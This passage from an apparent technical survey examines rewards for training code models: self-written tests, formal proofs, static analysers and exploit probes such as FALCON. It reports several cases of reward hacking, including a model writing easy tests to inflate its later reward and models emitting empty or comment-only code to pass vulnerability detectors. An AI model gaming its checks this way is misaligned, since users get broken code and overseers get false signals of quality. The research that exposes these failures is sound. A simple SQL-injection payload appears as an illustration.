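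The researchers compared this with their own method, MONA, which trains each step only on its immediate reward, so the model gains nothing later by writing easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on the held-out tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward reached the test-writing step, and the researchers ran each method ten times. This is good evidence that the model wrote easy tests because they raised its later reward.

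The experiment's prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to show an improvement. Farquhar and colleagues believe this affected what the model tried during training. They report that without this prompt, ordinary training still leads to the same hacking, but a model trained with MONA learns nothing new. MONA also can't stop the model from storing the ten expected answers in its program, as candidate D does, because that takes only one step.

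Sol-Ver partly guards against easy tests by picking tests with varied expected outputs, so a program that always returns the same value fails. But the tests can still miss difficult cases, such as a number exactly at a limit.

### Letting execution supply the answer

If the task is to predict what a program does, running the program gives the right answer. *Absolute Zero* (2025) builds its training on this. The model proposes a program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. It rejects programs that have syntax errors, are unsafe to run or give different outputs on different runs. Each accepted combination can become one of three kinds of task:

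- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

The misreading of "between" does no harm here, because nobody asked for a program that includes 10 and 20. If the proposed program keeps x when 10 < x < 20, its output for [5, 10, 15, 20] is [15], and a model that predicts [15] is right. For deduction and abduction, running the program is an exact check. But these tasks are about what a given program does, and a user usually wants to know whether a program does what they asked for. Training on these tasks may help with that too, but the check doesn't measure it.

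Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) raise another limitation in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They argue that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of Python but very little about what real software projects contain. Their system therefore starts from real repositories. One model both inserts bugs into working code and repairs them. It gets the source code and the installed libraries, and has to work out how to run the project's tests.

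The system checks each bug by running those tests. Enough of them must pass before the bug goes in and fail afterwards, and undoing the change to any one file must make at least one failing test pass again. The model also removes or weakens some of the tests that reveal the bug. In the repair role, it sees the original versions of those tests instead of a written description, and it must make all the relevant tests pass. If it fixes the bug in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for inserting the bug is

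- −1 if the bug fails the checks,
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

A bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.775, while one that it repairs in seven of eight gets −0.575. The formula favors bugs that the model can fix but usually doesn't. With a plain prompt, the model mostly inserted superficial one-line bugs that it learned little from. Instructions to delete whole pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. Failed repairs also became new bugs to fix.

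Self-play training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a version trained on human-written issues and tests, even though the benchmarks use natural-language task descriptions, which were absent from self-play. The model wrote the bugs, but the developers' code and tests still defined correct behaviour.

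*SWE-growth* (2026) is a more recent system of this kind. It trains one model to insert bugs like those a second model, the student, recently failed to fix. A third model, the teacher, doesn't change during training and attempts the same repairs with the same budget. If the teacher succeeds where the student fails, the bug is hard for the student but not impossible.

### Proof as a reward

A test checks code on one input, but a formal proof can cover every input the function accepts. The proof needs a specification, which states precisely what those inputs are and what must be true of the output. A program called a verifier then checks whether the code meets the specification.

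In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on this signal, using Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. In each round, the model makes ten attempts at every specification, writing both the code and the hints that Verus needs for the proof. Fine-tuning then uses at most one verified solution for each specification. A proposer takes 12 specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the model solved it, and writes new ones at each level, which join the collection for the next round.

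Training started from 274 specifications. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt in two other sets, averaged over five runs.

| Method | MBPP-Verified | HumanEval-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 50 examples, no training | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the starting specifications only | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| The same without checking solutions | 11.3 | 7.8 |

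Without the verifier, the model trained on all its solutions, right or wrong, and most of the gain disappeared. The paper's headline 9.6-fold improvement comes from a different experiment, in which training started from the benchmark's own specifications. The comparison method scored only 3.8 percent there, less than prompting without training, so the ratio makes the gain look larger than it is.

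Unless the verifier itself has a bug, this check never accepts a program that violates the specification. It does reject some correct programs, because Verus can't find a proof for all of them. Wilf and colleagues therefore chose fine-tuning over GRPO, so that training wouldn't penalise those programs.

The verifier can't check whether the specification describes the intended behavior. One example in the paper specifies a function that finds the largest number in a list. The specification requires that no number in the list is greater than the result and that the result is in the list. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest value its number type can hold, would meet the specification, and Verus would prove it correct for every list.

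A specification can also be empty because its input conditions contradict each other. If it accepts only inputs that are both above and below zero, any program meets it, because no such input exists. The system filters new specifications, and on average only 47.7 percent of the distinct ones pass. But the filter checks whether Verus can process the specification with a placeholder instead of a real program, so it doesn't detect missing conditions. Nothing discourages the proposer from writing trivial specifications either, because a quarter of the requests it receives are for easy ones. Wilf and colleagues don't report how many were trivial. The gains on the two benchmarks, whose specifications come from human-written problems, suggest that enough of the generated specifications were useful.

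In this training, the specification is the whole task, so there is no separate request for it to misstate. But most people describe what they want in ordinary language, which someone has to translate into a specification. If a model does the translation and again reads "between 10 and 20" as excluding both ends, Verus will reject every program that includes 10 and 20 and accept one that leaves them out, with a proof that it meets the mistaken specification for every possible list.

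## Security judged by reading the code

Someone has to write a test suite or a formal specification for each task, but some security requirements are the same for almost every program. For example, a user's text should never become part of a database command. A static analyser can therefore use the same rules to check code for thousands of tasks, without running the code or needing a description of what it should do.

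### Following a visitor's text to the database

Candidate B, the hotel function that is open to SQL injection, might look like this in Python:

```python
def find_rooms(low, high):
    query = "SELECT * FROM rooms WHERE price >= " + low + " AND price <= " + high
    return cursor.execute(query).fetchall()
```

An analyser can find the vulnerability in four steps:

1. It marks the sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and the sinks, where such data could do harm. Here the sources are `low` and `high`, which come from the web form, and the sink is the query that `cursor.execute` sends to the database.
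2. It gives a variable a new name each time the program assigns a value to it. If the function stores the visitor's text in `high` and later replaces it with a checked number, the two become `high_1` and `high_2`, so the analyser can tell which one the query uses.
3. It follows the data from each source. Both prices become part of `query`, and `query` goes to the database.
4. It looks for a sanitising step on that path, meaning one that makes the data harmless. If it finds none, it reports the path as CWE-89, the number for SQL injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of kinds of software weakness.

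In candidate E, which uses parameters, the visitor's text never enters the query, so the analyser has nothing to report.

The last step causes many of the errors. Suppose B converted each price with Python's `float` function before adding it to the query. `200 OR 1=1` is not a number, so the program would stop with an error before it reached the database. But an analyser with no rule for `float` would still report the path, which is a false alarm. Suppose instead that B removed all quotation marks from the text, a common but weak defence. An analyser that accepts this as sanitising would report nothing, but the attack would still work because `200 OR 1=1` contains no quotation marks.

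Sources are also hard to identify in a short piece of code. Nothing inside `find_rooms` shows that its arguments come from a web form. An analyser that treats every argument as untrusted raises false alarms about functions that only trusted code calls, and one that doesn't can miss real attacks.

"No finding" can therefore mean that the code is safe, that the analyser failed to trace the data, that it has no rule for the weakness, or that there was no code to analyse, as with candidate A.

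### How often the tools are right

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked a small sample of model-written programs by hand and compared their verdicts with those of three static analysers and two language models. The analysers were Bandit, Bearer and CodeQL, the one most research on secure code generation uses. The results cover 21 vulnerable programs and 21 safe ones.

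| Tool | Vulnerable programs accepted | Safe programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 19 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bandit | 18 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Bearer | 12 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

CodeQL raised no false alarms, but it accepted 40 of the 42 programs. Llama rejected all 42. Neither would make a useful reward on code like this, because each gave all or nearly all of the programs the same verdict. The sample is small and all the programs came from one model, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

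The tools' results also differed on a much larger set of programming tasks. For code from one model, CodeQL found no vulnerability in 98.8 percent of programs, Bandit in 74.8 percent and Bearer in 65.4 percent.

One of CodeQL's misses shows that people can also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. The task was to write a function that runs a given backup script and logs the result, and the model's function passed whatever script name it received to the shell. Dai and colleagues count this as command injection because nothing checks the script for malicious commands. But the function was supposed to run the script it was given, so whether this is dangerous depends on who chooses the script, which the code alone doesn't show.

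### REAL

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used source-to-sink analysis as a training reward. They found CodeQL ineffective on their tasks, so they wrote their own detector for 18 CWEs, including SQL injection, command injection, weak cryptography and missing authorisation checks. The detector takes the order of statements into account but doesn't distinguish between different calls to the same function. They consider this good enough for short, self-contained programs. The detector uses rules of thumb to recognise sanitising steps and reports a vulnerability when in doubt.

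Their system, REAL, calculates

reward = α × security + (1 − α) × function

The reward for code that runs is a weighted average of its security and function scores, with the weights set by α. The security score is 1 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and the function score is the fraction of unit tests passed. Code that doesn't run gets −1. With equal weights, candidate E, which is correct and secure, gets 1, and F, which has a syntax error, gets −1. The empty function A gets 0.5 because it has no vulnerability, and B, which is open to injection, also gets 0.5 because it passes the tests.

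The reward includes tests because, in early experiments that rewarded only the detector's verdict, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. Such programs have no path from a source to a sink, so the detector doesn't flag them. The penalty for code that doesn't run wouldn't prevent this, because a Python file that contains only comments runs without an error.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO in which a second model estimates the expected reward. They used two sets of security tasks: SecCodePLT+, with 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks covering 17 CWEs, and SafeSQL, with 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all about database queries. The table compares the full reward with each half of it. Each cell gives, in order, the percentage of test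 tasks on which the program passed all unit tests, the percentage on which the detector found nothing, and the percentage on which both were true (the joint rate).

| Reward | 0.5B, SecCodePLT+ | 7B, SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B, SafeSQL | 7B, SafeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13 / 36 / 4 | 30 / 39 / 11 | 41 / 54 / 20 | 65 / 88 / 59 |
| Tests only | 73 / 14 / 9 | 78 / 35 / 29 | 78 / 5 / 2 | 87 / 6 / 4 |
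| Detector only | 7 / 93 / 7 | 34 / 84 / 29 | 35 / 100 / 35 | 64 / 100 / 64 |
| Both (REAL) | 59 / 80 / 40 | 76 / 83 / 62 | 76 / 89 / 69 | 86 / 100 / 86 |

When the detector was the only reward, the smallest model wrote code that passed the security check on 93 percent of the SecCodePLT+ tasks, but nearly all of that code failed the tests. The 7-billion-parameter model didn't lose its ability to write working code in the same way, and on SecCodePLT+ that ability improved slightly. Rewarding security alone therefore doesn't always lead to useless programs, but it doesn't penalize them either.

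Training on tests alone had the opposite effect, lowering the 7-billion-parameter model's security score on SafeSQL from 88 to 6 percent. B and E get the same reward from the tests, so the reward doesn't favor query parameters, but that doesn't explain why the model almost completely stopped using them. Yao and colleagues give no reason for the drop. Perhaps queries made by joining text were slightly more likely to run correctly early in training, and the updates amplified the difference.

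One SafeSQL example shows how the two halves of the full reward work together. The 0.5-billion-parameter model first wrote a query that was open to injection and used AND where the task called for OR. Later in training it used query parameters but still had the wrong condition. By the end it used the right condition and converted the price to a number before using it. The security reward levelled off earlier than the test reward, so late in training most of the remaining signal came from the tests.

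The same method also worked for type errors. When MyPy, a type checker for Python, replaced the security detector, the 7-billion-parameter model's joint rate on ordinary programming problems rose from 11 to 62 percent. Training with tests alone as the reward raised it to only 12 percent.

### A detector that grades its own training

All the security scores in the table come from the detector that supplied the reward. A model could raise them by writing safer code or by learning which insecure code the detector misses. Distinguishing the two requires an independent check, such as attacking the running programs.

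A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning gives some reason for doubt. Yao and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate SecCodePLT+'s reference solutions, which are meant to be secure. It passed all the tests on 87 percent of tasks, more than with REAL, but the detector cleared only 51 percent of its programs. Either the model failed to copy the references' precautions, or the detector raises many false alarms on this kind of code. If it does raise many false alarms, some of REAL's gain would come from the model learning a style that avoids them. Yao and colleagues partly intended this, as they wanted the reward to favour code that is easier to analyse.

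When hand-written security tests replaced the detector as the source of the security reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's joint rate on SecCodePLT+ was 32 percent, compared with 62 percent with the detector. This comparison is biased towards the detector, because the detector also graded the programs' security. But the share of programs that passed the functional tests, which the detector does not grade, was also lower, at 63 percent compared with 76. So the detector may have been the better training signal here, though by less than the 30-point gap in joint rates.

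### When writing no code is the safest answer

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) also encountered the empty-code problem in *PurpCode*, with a different analyser and a larger model. They first fine-tuned the model on reasoning that lists the security rules relevant to a request, for example that Python's `yaml.safe_load` is safer than `yaml.load` for reading a settings file. They then trained it with GRPO, using Amazon's CodeGuru analyser to judge the code. CodeGuru is slow to start, so they combined many programs into one mock project for each analysis, which let them check thousands of programs in under a minute.

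At first, any response in which the analyser found no vulnerability earned 1, and the model learned to get this reward by writing no code. Liu and colleagues couldn't give all responses without code 0, because the model is supposed to refuse requests for malicious code. Instead, they gave 1 to code in which the analyser found no vulnerability, 0.8 to refusals without code, and 0 to vulnerable code. Writing code then earns more on average than refusing only if the code has more than an 80 percent chance of passing the analyser.

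The new reward still doesn't check whether the code on a security task works, so a trivial function with no vulnerability earns the full reward. Liu and colleagues protect the model's general ability by including other tasks with unit tests, so the model is trained for correctness and security mostly on different requests.

The results suggest that judging security by reading the code has limits. Liu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model beat leading models of 2025 on two benchmarks that count only detected vulnerabilities. On one of them, CodeGuru found no vulnerabilities in 80.8 percent of the model's answers, compared with 67.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. But on the Python part of CWEval, a benchmark that requires code to be both correct and secure, the model scored 48 percent, compared with 76 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to their base model's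 weaker coding ability, and report that their training did improve its CWEval score.

### Training a model to find vulnerabilities

Besides making errors, static analysers have practical problems as rewards. They cover a fixed list of weaknesses and languages, many are slow, and some need a complete program that compiles. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces the analyser with an 8-billion-parameter language model, in a system called SecCoderX.

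The programming tasks are based on collections of real vulnerable code that other researchers had made for training vulnerability detectors. Each entry is labeled with its CWE. For each vulnerable snippet, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested several projects in which such code might appear, then wrote a task for each project that was meant to lead a model to make the same mistake. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs and five languages.

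The detector first learned to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations of why labelled snippets were or weren't vulnerable. It then trained with GRPO on other labelled snippets, with a reward for correct verdicts.

Since each task was written to provoke a particular weakness, the system can give the detector a specific CWE to check for, such as SQL injection, which is easier than checking for any weakness at all. Averaged over four benchmarks, naming the CWE raised recall, the share of vulnerable programs that the detector catches, from 79 to 81 percent, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, from 54 to 59 percent. However, a program that avoids the named weakness but contains a different one can earn the full security reward.

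These error rates are high for a reward. With a recall of 81 percent, the detector accepts about one in five vulnerable programs. If half the programs are vulnerable, its precision of 59 percent means it also rejects about 55 percent of the safe ones. The error rates may be lower during training, because some of the benchmarks pair a vulnerable function with its corrected version, and the two can differ by only a line or two.

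The 24,000 tasks have no unit tests, so SecCoderX protects functionality indirectly. Before training, the model writes one solution to each task, and the reward favours programs that resemble it:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 if the answer puts its code in a marked block. The security score is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the program has between 30 percent fewer and 50 percent more lines than the original solution, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50 percent shorter, and −2 otherwise. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, compares the program's syntax tree with that of the original solution.

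A program that passes the detector, is about as long as the original and has a similarity of 0.8 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. A vulnerable program of the same length earns 2. An empty code block also passes the detector, but it earns 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3, so the model earns more by writing vulnerable code than by writing none.

Similarity to the original solution is a weak substitute for correctness. If the original was wrong, the reward reinforces the mistake. The reward also barely distinguishes candidate C from candidate E, because their syntax trees can be the same except for the comparison operators.

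Wu and colleagues tested the system on two security benchmarks that use their own checks, so these scores, unlike REAL's, don't depend on the detector that supplied the reward. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of secure programs rose from 47.6 to 54.0 percent, and the average functionality score fell only from 57.3 to 56.3. A joint score that gives secure programs credit for how well they work rose from 32.5 to 35.8. Two earlier methods that also trained on secure code examples, SafeCoder and ProSec, lowered the joint score to about 20.

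The headline improvement of about 10 percent is a gain of 3.4 points. One of the two benchmarks had no tests, so another language model judged functionality. On CWEval, which has tests, the joint score rose by only 1.4 points. When Wu and colleagues left the similarity term out of the reward, functionality fell by 5.6 points, but security rose by 2.0 and the joint score rose slightly. The similarity term therefore preserves functionality, but it may also block some useful security fixes.

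### Rewards for the tokens that make code safe

A vulnerability often depends on a few tokens, such as a missing bounds check, but the rewards described so far apply to the whole program. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRCode, which mainly gives extra reward to the tokens that make a program secure. Yang and colleagues instead used compiler messages to penalise faulty lines in web apps.

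A much larger teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a security measure. Each marked token earns an extra 0.2. If the teacher finds vulnerabilities, it also sets a penalty based on their number and severity, and the system divides that penalty equally among all the tokens. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because a missing check doesn't correspond to any particular token. The system adds both amounts to the score from a separate reward model.

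The training data come from 3,289 samples of real vulnerable code, mainly in C and C++. DeepSeek-R1 repaired the samples, and the researchers filtered the repairs using CodeQL and human spot checks. They turned the filtered data into 2,500 tasks of three kinds. They first trained the model on examples of detecting and repairing vulnerabilities, then used the token-level reward to train it to write secure code.

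The table shows part of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, in percent. The CWEval score is the share of programs that are both correct and secure, and the CodeLMSec score is the share in which CodeQL finds nothing.

| Training | CWEval, C and C++ | CodeLMSec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8 | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards (SRCode) | 38.5 | 88.7 |

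Reinforcement learning lowered both scores unless it included the token rewards. In one CWEval task, the program has to read a position in a list and return −1 if the position is invalid. The code from the model trained with ordinary PPO checked the position but shut down the whole program if it was invalid, which would let anyone crash it with a bad input. SRCode's version returned −1.

SRCode doesn't include unit tests in its reward. It relies on the fine-tuning stage and the separate reward model to preserve functionality, and the trained model did as well as before or slightly better on two general coding benchmarks. The evidence for the gain on CWEval is weak, though. Nearly all the published C and C++ scores are multiples of 1/52, so the rise from 28.9 to 38.5 percent probably reflects only five more solved tasks. The bonus may also encourage unnecessary code, because it is added for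 every marked token and a program with more checks therefore receives a larger bonus. Quan and colleagues also point out that the teacher's knowledge of security limits what the model can learn.

### Programs made secure by deleting code

Dai and colleagues also tested how earlier methods for secure code generation affect working programs. The final version of their study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026. It covers SafeCoder and three other methods. SVEN steers a model with a trained prefix, CodeGuard+ restricts which tokens the model can choose, and PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt until an analyser such as Bandit finds nothing. None of the four uses an analyser's verdict as a training reward, but PromSec searches for code that satisfies an analyser, so it could find the same shortcuts.

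The researchers ran unit tests and three analysers on the same programs. Earlier studies had usually measured functionality and security on separate tasks, which can hide a method that makes code secure by breaking it. In one example, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a function that created files and passed every test but was open to an attack through the file path. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the imports and the first line of the function, and the analysers found no problems.

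Of about 146 DeepSeek-Coder programs that worked but were vulnerable, PromSec turned 63 into programs that passed the analysers but failed the tests. Dai and colleagues read all 63 and found that PromSec had removed the vulnerable code in 92 percent of them. For the other three methods, the figure was 60 to 75 percent. Some of the remaining programs were unrelated to the task or were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated many times.

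A security score can be misleading on its own. With PromSec, the share of GPT-3.5's programs in which Bandit found nothing rose from 75 to 85 percent. But the share that passed all their tests fell from 51 to 32 percent, and the share that passed both the tests and all three analysers fell from 32 to 24 percent.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found an even larger gap on 67 Python tasks whose tests check both function and security. CodeQL reported no vulnerability in 98.5 percent of PromSec's programs, but 60 percent didn't work and only 13.3 percent passed the tests. SVEN and SafeCoder scored about 65 percent with CodeQL and under 6 percent with the tests. Some of these failures come from the underlying models rather than the methods. The models that SVEN was built on solved fewer than 19 percent of HumanEval's short problems even without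 it, so many of their programs would have failed anyway.

A security score can also hide broken code. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common measure that leaves out duplicates and programs that don't compile. If a model writes 25 programs, 20 of them don't compile and CodeQL finds no vulnerabilities in the other five, the score is 100 percent. The researchers therefore measured functionality separately, and found that directly changing a model's parameters to make its code more secure also made it worse at general programming. Further training on ordinary coding tasks recovered 12 to 16 points of accuracy.

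These problems also affect newer methods. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of code quality and re-ran 66 of their techniques on one recent model, Gemma 4 31B. The security techniques reduced the number of detected vulnerabilities far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both correct and secure. In a related experiment on four models, Kadam compared ten techniques with sampling several programs and choosing the best, using the same amount of computation. Fine-tuning and repeated correction with an analyser outperformed sampling on only one measure, the number of problems that the analysers themselves reported.

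## Security judged by attacking the running program

An exploit test is a script that gives a program hostile input and records whether the program does something it should never do, such as reveal another customer's data. Running one on the hotel's search form shows whether converting the prices to numbers protects the form, which an analyser can't determine if it has no rule for Python's `float` function.

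The script could attack candidate B, which pastes the visitor's text into its query, by calling `find_rooms("100", "200 OR 1=1")` on the test database. B returns all four rooms, including the one at 80 euros. With the `float` conversion, the same call returns nothing.

The script also has to look for the right evidence. If it reported a successful attack whenever a room above 200 euros came back, candidate E could fail on SQLite, a widely used database, even though E sends the prices as parameters and so isn't open to injection. SQLite ranks any text above any number, so it would treat `200 OR 1=1` as higher than any price and return the 350-euro room, which is a minor bug rather than an injection. The 80-euro room is better evidence, because only B returns it. Many exploit tests instead use a canary, which is a distinctive value planted where the program should never read it, such as in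 the table of guests' addresses. If the canary appears in the output, the attack has worked.

### Crashes as evidence

Memory errors in C, such as reading past the end of an array, often go unnoticed. A sanitiser exposes them by adding checks to the program when it is compiled. If the program then makes such an error while running, it stops and reports the type of error and the line that caused it.

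*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a training reward based on these reports. The model gets a C or C++ project and a description of a known vulnerability, and has to write an input that triggers it. The reward depends on the error type and crash location in the sanitiser's report for the known vulnerability. A crash alone isn't enough, because a large project can crash in dozens of unrelated ways. The developers decided against a language model as the judge because its verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

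That model learns to attack programs, but the result of an attack can also be used to reward repairs. According to *Reinforcement Building* (2026), recent benchmarks for repairing vulnerabilities supply an input that triggers the flaw, and running that input on the repaired program gives a yes-or-no result that can serve as a reward.

A successful attack proves a flaw only if the attack script is sound. A failed attack is weak evidence that the code is secure, since even the empty function A resists every attack. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses functional tests alongside security tests and limits its claims about security to the attacks it tests.

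### Flaws that no single run shows

Some flaws don't appear in any one run, even with the right input. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. They asked a coding agent to write the function that checks a password against the stored one. These checks are slow by design, so when an account has no usable password, the secure version performs a fake check that takes about as long as a real one. The agent's version returned immediately for those accounts.

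Both versions give the right answer every time, and neither crashes or leaks a canary. But an attacker who times the responses can learn which accounts are real, because some usernames get a faster reply than names that don't exist. The flaw is a difference between runs, so a checker has to compare several. A checker also needs a series of session tokens to detect that they are predictable, since a single token can look random.

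Timing is also a poor basis for a reward, because a busy training machine can slow any run. Instead of measuring time, a test could check that the program performs the fake calculation, but it would reject a program that hid the timing difference another way.

### How FALCON attacks a program

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, October 2026) describes FALCON, the most complete attempt to use attacks as a reward. FALCON separates finding an attack from deciding whether the attack worked.

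A language model, the attacker, reads the task and the new code and writes short scripts called probes, usually five to ten for each function that changed. Each probe calls the function with one hostile input and prints what happened. The attacker isn't allowed to state the correct result, because a wrong expectation would produce a wrong verdict. The sandbox contains real files, so a probe can plant a canary file outside the folder the program is supposed to use. Network requests and system commands don't run, but the probe records what the program tried to send.

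The attacker can also fool the checker by accident. A probe for the hotel function might itself read a guest's address from the database and print it, which would look like a leak. FALCON applies nine rules before a probe runs and three afterwards. They reject probes that replace the function under attack, perform the forbidden operation themselves, or produce evidence that can't be traced to the function in the execution record. On a set of repository tasks, these rules rejected 11.4 percent of 24,515 probes, most of them after they had run.

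A verifier then examines the record of each remaining run in up to three stages:

1. If the program crashed with a memory error or a sanitiser stopped it, the verdict is "insecure".
2. Otherwise, 21 hand-written detectors look for signs of particular weaknesses. The one for SQL injection checks whether the hostile text is inside the query that reached the database instead of in a parameter. The one for file access looks for a canary from outside the permitted folder. If no detector fires, a simple rule marks runs with nothing suspicious in them as secure.
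3. A language model judges the runs that are still undecided. It sees the record of the run but not the code.

The SQL detector would catch the version of B that only removes quotation marks, because the hostile text still reaches the database inside the query. An analyser might accept that version as safe.

Le and colleagues leave out the third stage during training. The security reward is 0 if either of the first two stages detects a violation and 1 otherwise, even when the verdict is uncertain or no probe produced usable evidence. They chose this because a false alarm would repeatedly penalise correct code, and the model might learn to write overcautious programs that refuse valid input.

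The drawback is more false accepts. A vulnerable program gets the full security reward if every probe misses the flaw, either by chance or because the program is organised too differently from what the probes were designed for. If the probes miss the flaws in every program in a GRPO group, the security reward has no effect on the update.

### Recognising an attack and finding one

Le and colleagues tested the verifier on CWEval, whose 119 tasks cover 31 kinds of weakness in five programming languages. They ran model-written programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, for which the right verdict was known. The table shows the percentage of insecure cases each checker caught and the percentage of secure cases it wrongly flagged.

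| Checker | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON, crashes only | 68.34 | 2.16 |
| FALCON, crashes and detectors | 97.38 | 2.33 |
| FALCON, all three stages (GPT-5-mini) | 99.83 | 2.73 |
| CodeQL, reading the code | 33.58 | 17.95 |
| GPT-5.2, reading the code | 71.95 | 50.43 |
| GPT-5.2, reading the record of the run | 99.82 | 23.92 |

GPT-5.2 was much better at judging what a program had done than what its code might do. This supports the idea behind FALCON, since a run shows one concrete event out of the huge number the code allows.

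The comparison with CodeQL favours FALCON's verifier, which received the benchmark's inputs, including the hostile ones, and only had to recognise what they did. CodeQL had to find the flaw without them. In practice FALCON's attacker must also come up with the hostile input, which is harder. When GPT-5.4 attacked its own code, one probe per task exposed a violation in 20 percent of tasks, and 10 to 20 probes exposed one in 40 percent. GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest attacker in that comparison, reached only 17 percent with 10 to 20 probes. A real flaw can therefore easily go unnoticed, and the 97.38 percent applies only to flaws that a probe has already triggered.

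### Four signals for the same repairs

Before using FALCON for training, Le and colleagues compared it with three other signals in a simpler setting. GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for CWEval and then had up to five rounds to improve them, guided by one of the signals. Each signal gave its own estimate of how many programs were secure. The researchers separately measured the share of programs that were both correct and secure, using the benchmark's tests, which none of the signals used. The table shows the changes from the first round to the fifth, in percentage points.

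| Signal | Change in its own secure rate | Change in the held-out joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model judging the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacker that also writes the expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The programs were much more secure according to the language-model judge, but they did not improve overall on the held-out tests. Results varied widely by language, with the joint rate rising from 64 to 88 percent in Python but falling from 67 to 48 percent in C++. The attacker that also wrote the expected results was the closest to FALCON in design, so its failure is good evidence that the attacker's expectations should not be part of the verdict.

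These repairs don't change the model's parameters, and what a model learns from them may not last. Guo and colleagues gave three coding agents the security tests that their code had failed, and the agents fixed the code 85.7 percent of the time. In a new session where the same kind of weakness could arise, they introduced it again in 26.7 percent of attempts, compared with 27.5 percent for agents that had not been given the earlier failure.

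One remedy is to give the agent written rules. Guo and colleagues' system rewrites published security principles to address the agent's own failures, and keeps a change only if it makes code more secure in new runs without breaking much. On one benchmark, this raised the joint rate by 8.9 to 11.6 points without any training. Another remedy is to train the model on the signal.

### Training on observed violations

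Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on SecCodePLT+, the larger of REAL's two sets of security tasks. Half of the reward was the fraction of unit tests passed and the other half was a security score. For the security score, they compared FALCON with REAL's analyser and with SecCodePRM, a model trained to score code's security by reading it. They also tried averaging each pair of scores. They trained every version three times, using GRPO with eight rollouts per task.

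The table gives the joint rate, in percent, on SecCodePLT+'s test tasks. The rate is based on the benchmark's own unit and safety tests, which were not used in any reward.

| Security score in the reward | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25 | 70.87 |
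| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |

All six rewards rose during training. But when the smaller model was trained on either REAL's analyser or SecCodePRM alone, both of which judge code by reading it, its joint rate on the held-out tasks eventually fell while the reward kept rising. FALCON's held-out results stayed higher.

Combining FALCON with either of the other scores helped at both sizes, but combining REAL with SecCodePRM didn't, possibly because FALCON misses different flaws from the other two. FALCON can't detect a flaw that its probes never trigger, but an analyser or a trained model may still detect it. Conversely, a program that looks safe to the other score but fails under FALCON's attacks loses part of its reward. Averaging two scores also gives the programs in a group more distinct rewards, but this can't be the whole explanation, because it should then have helped REAL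 with SecCodePRM too.

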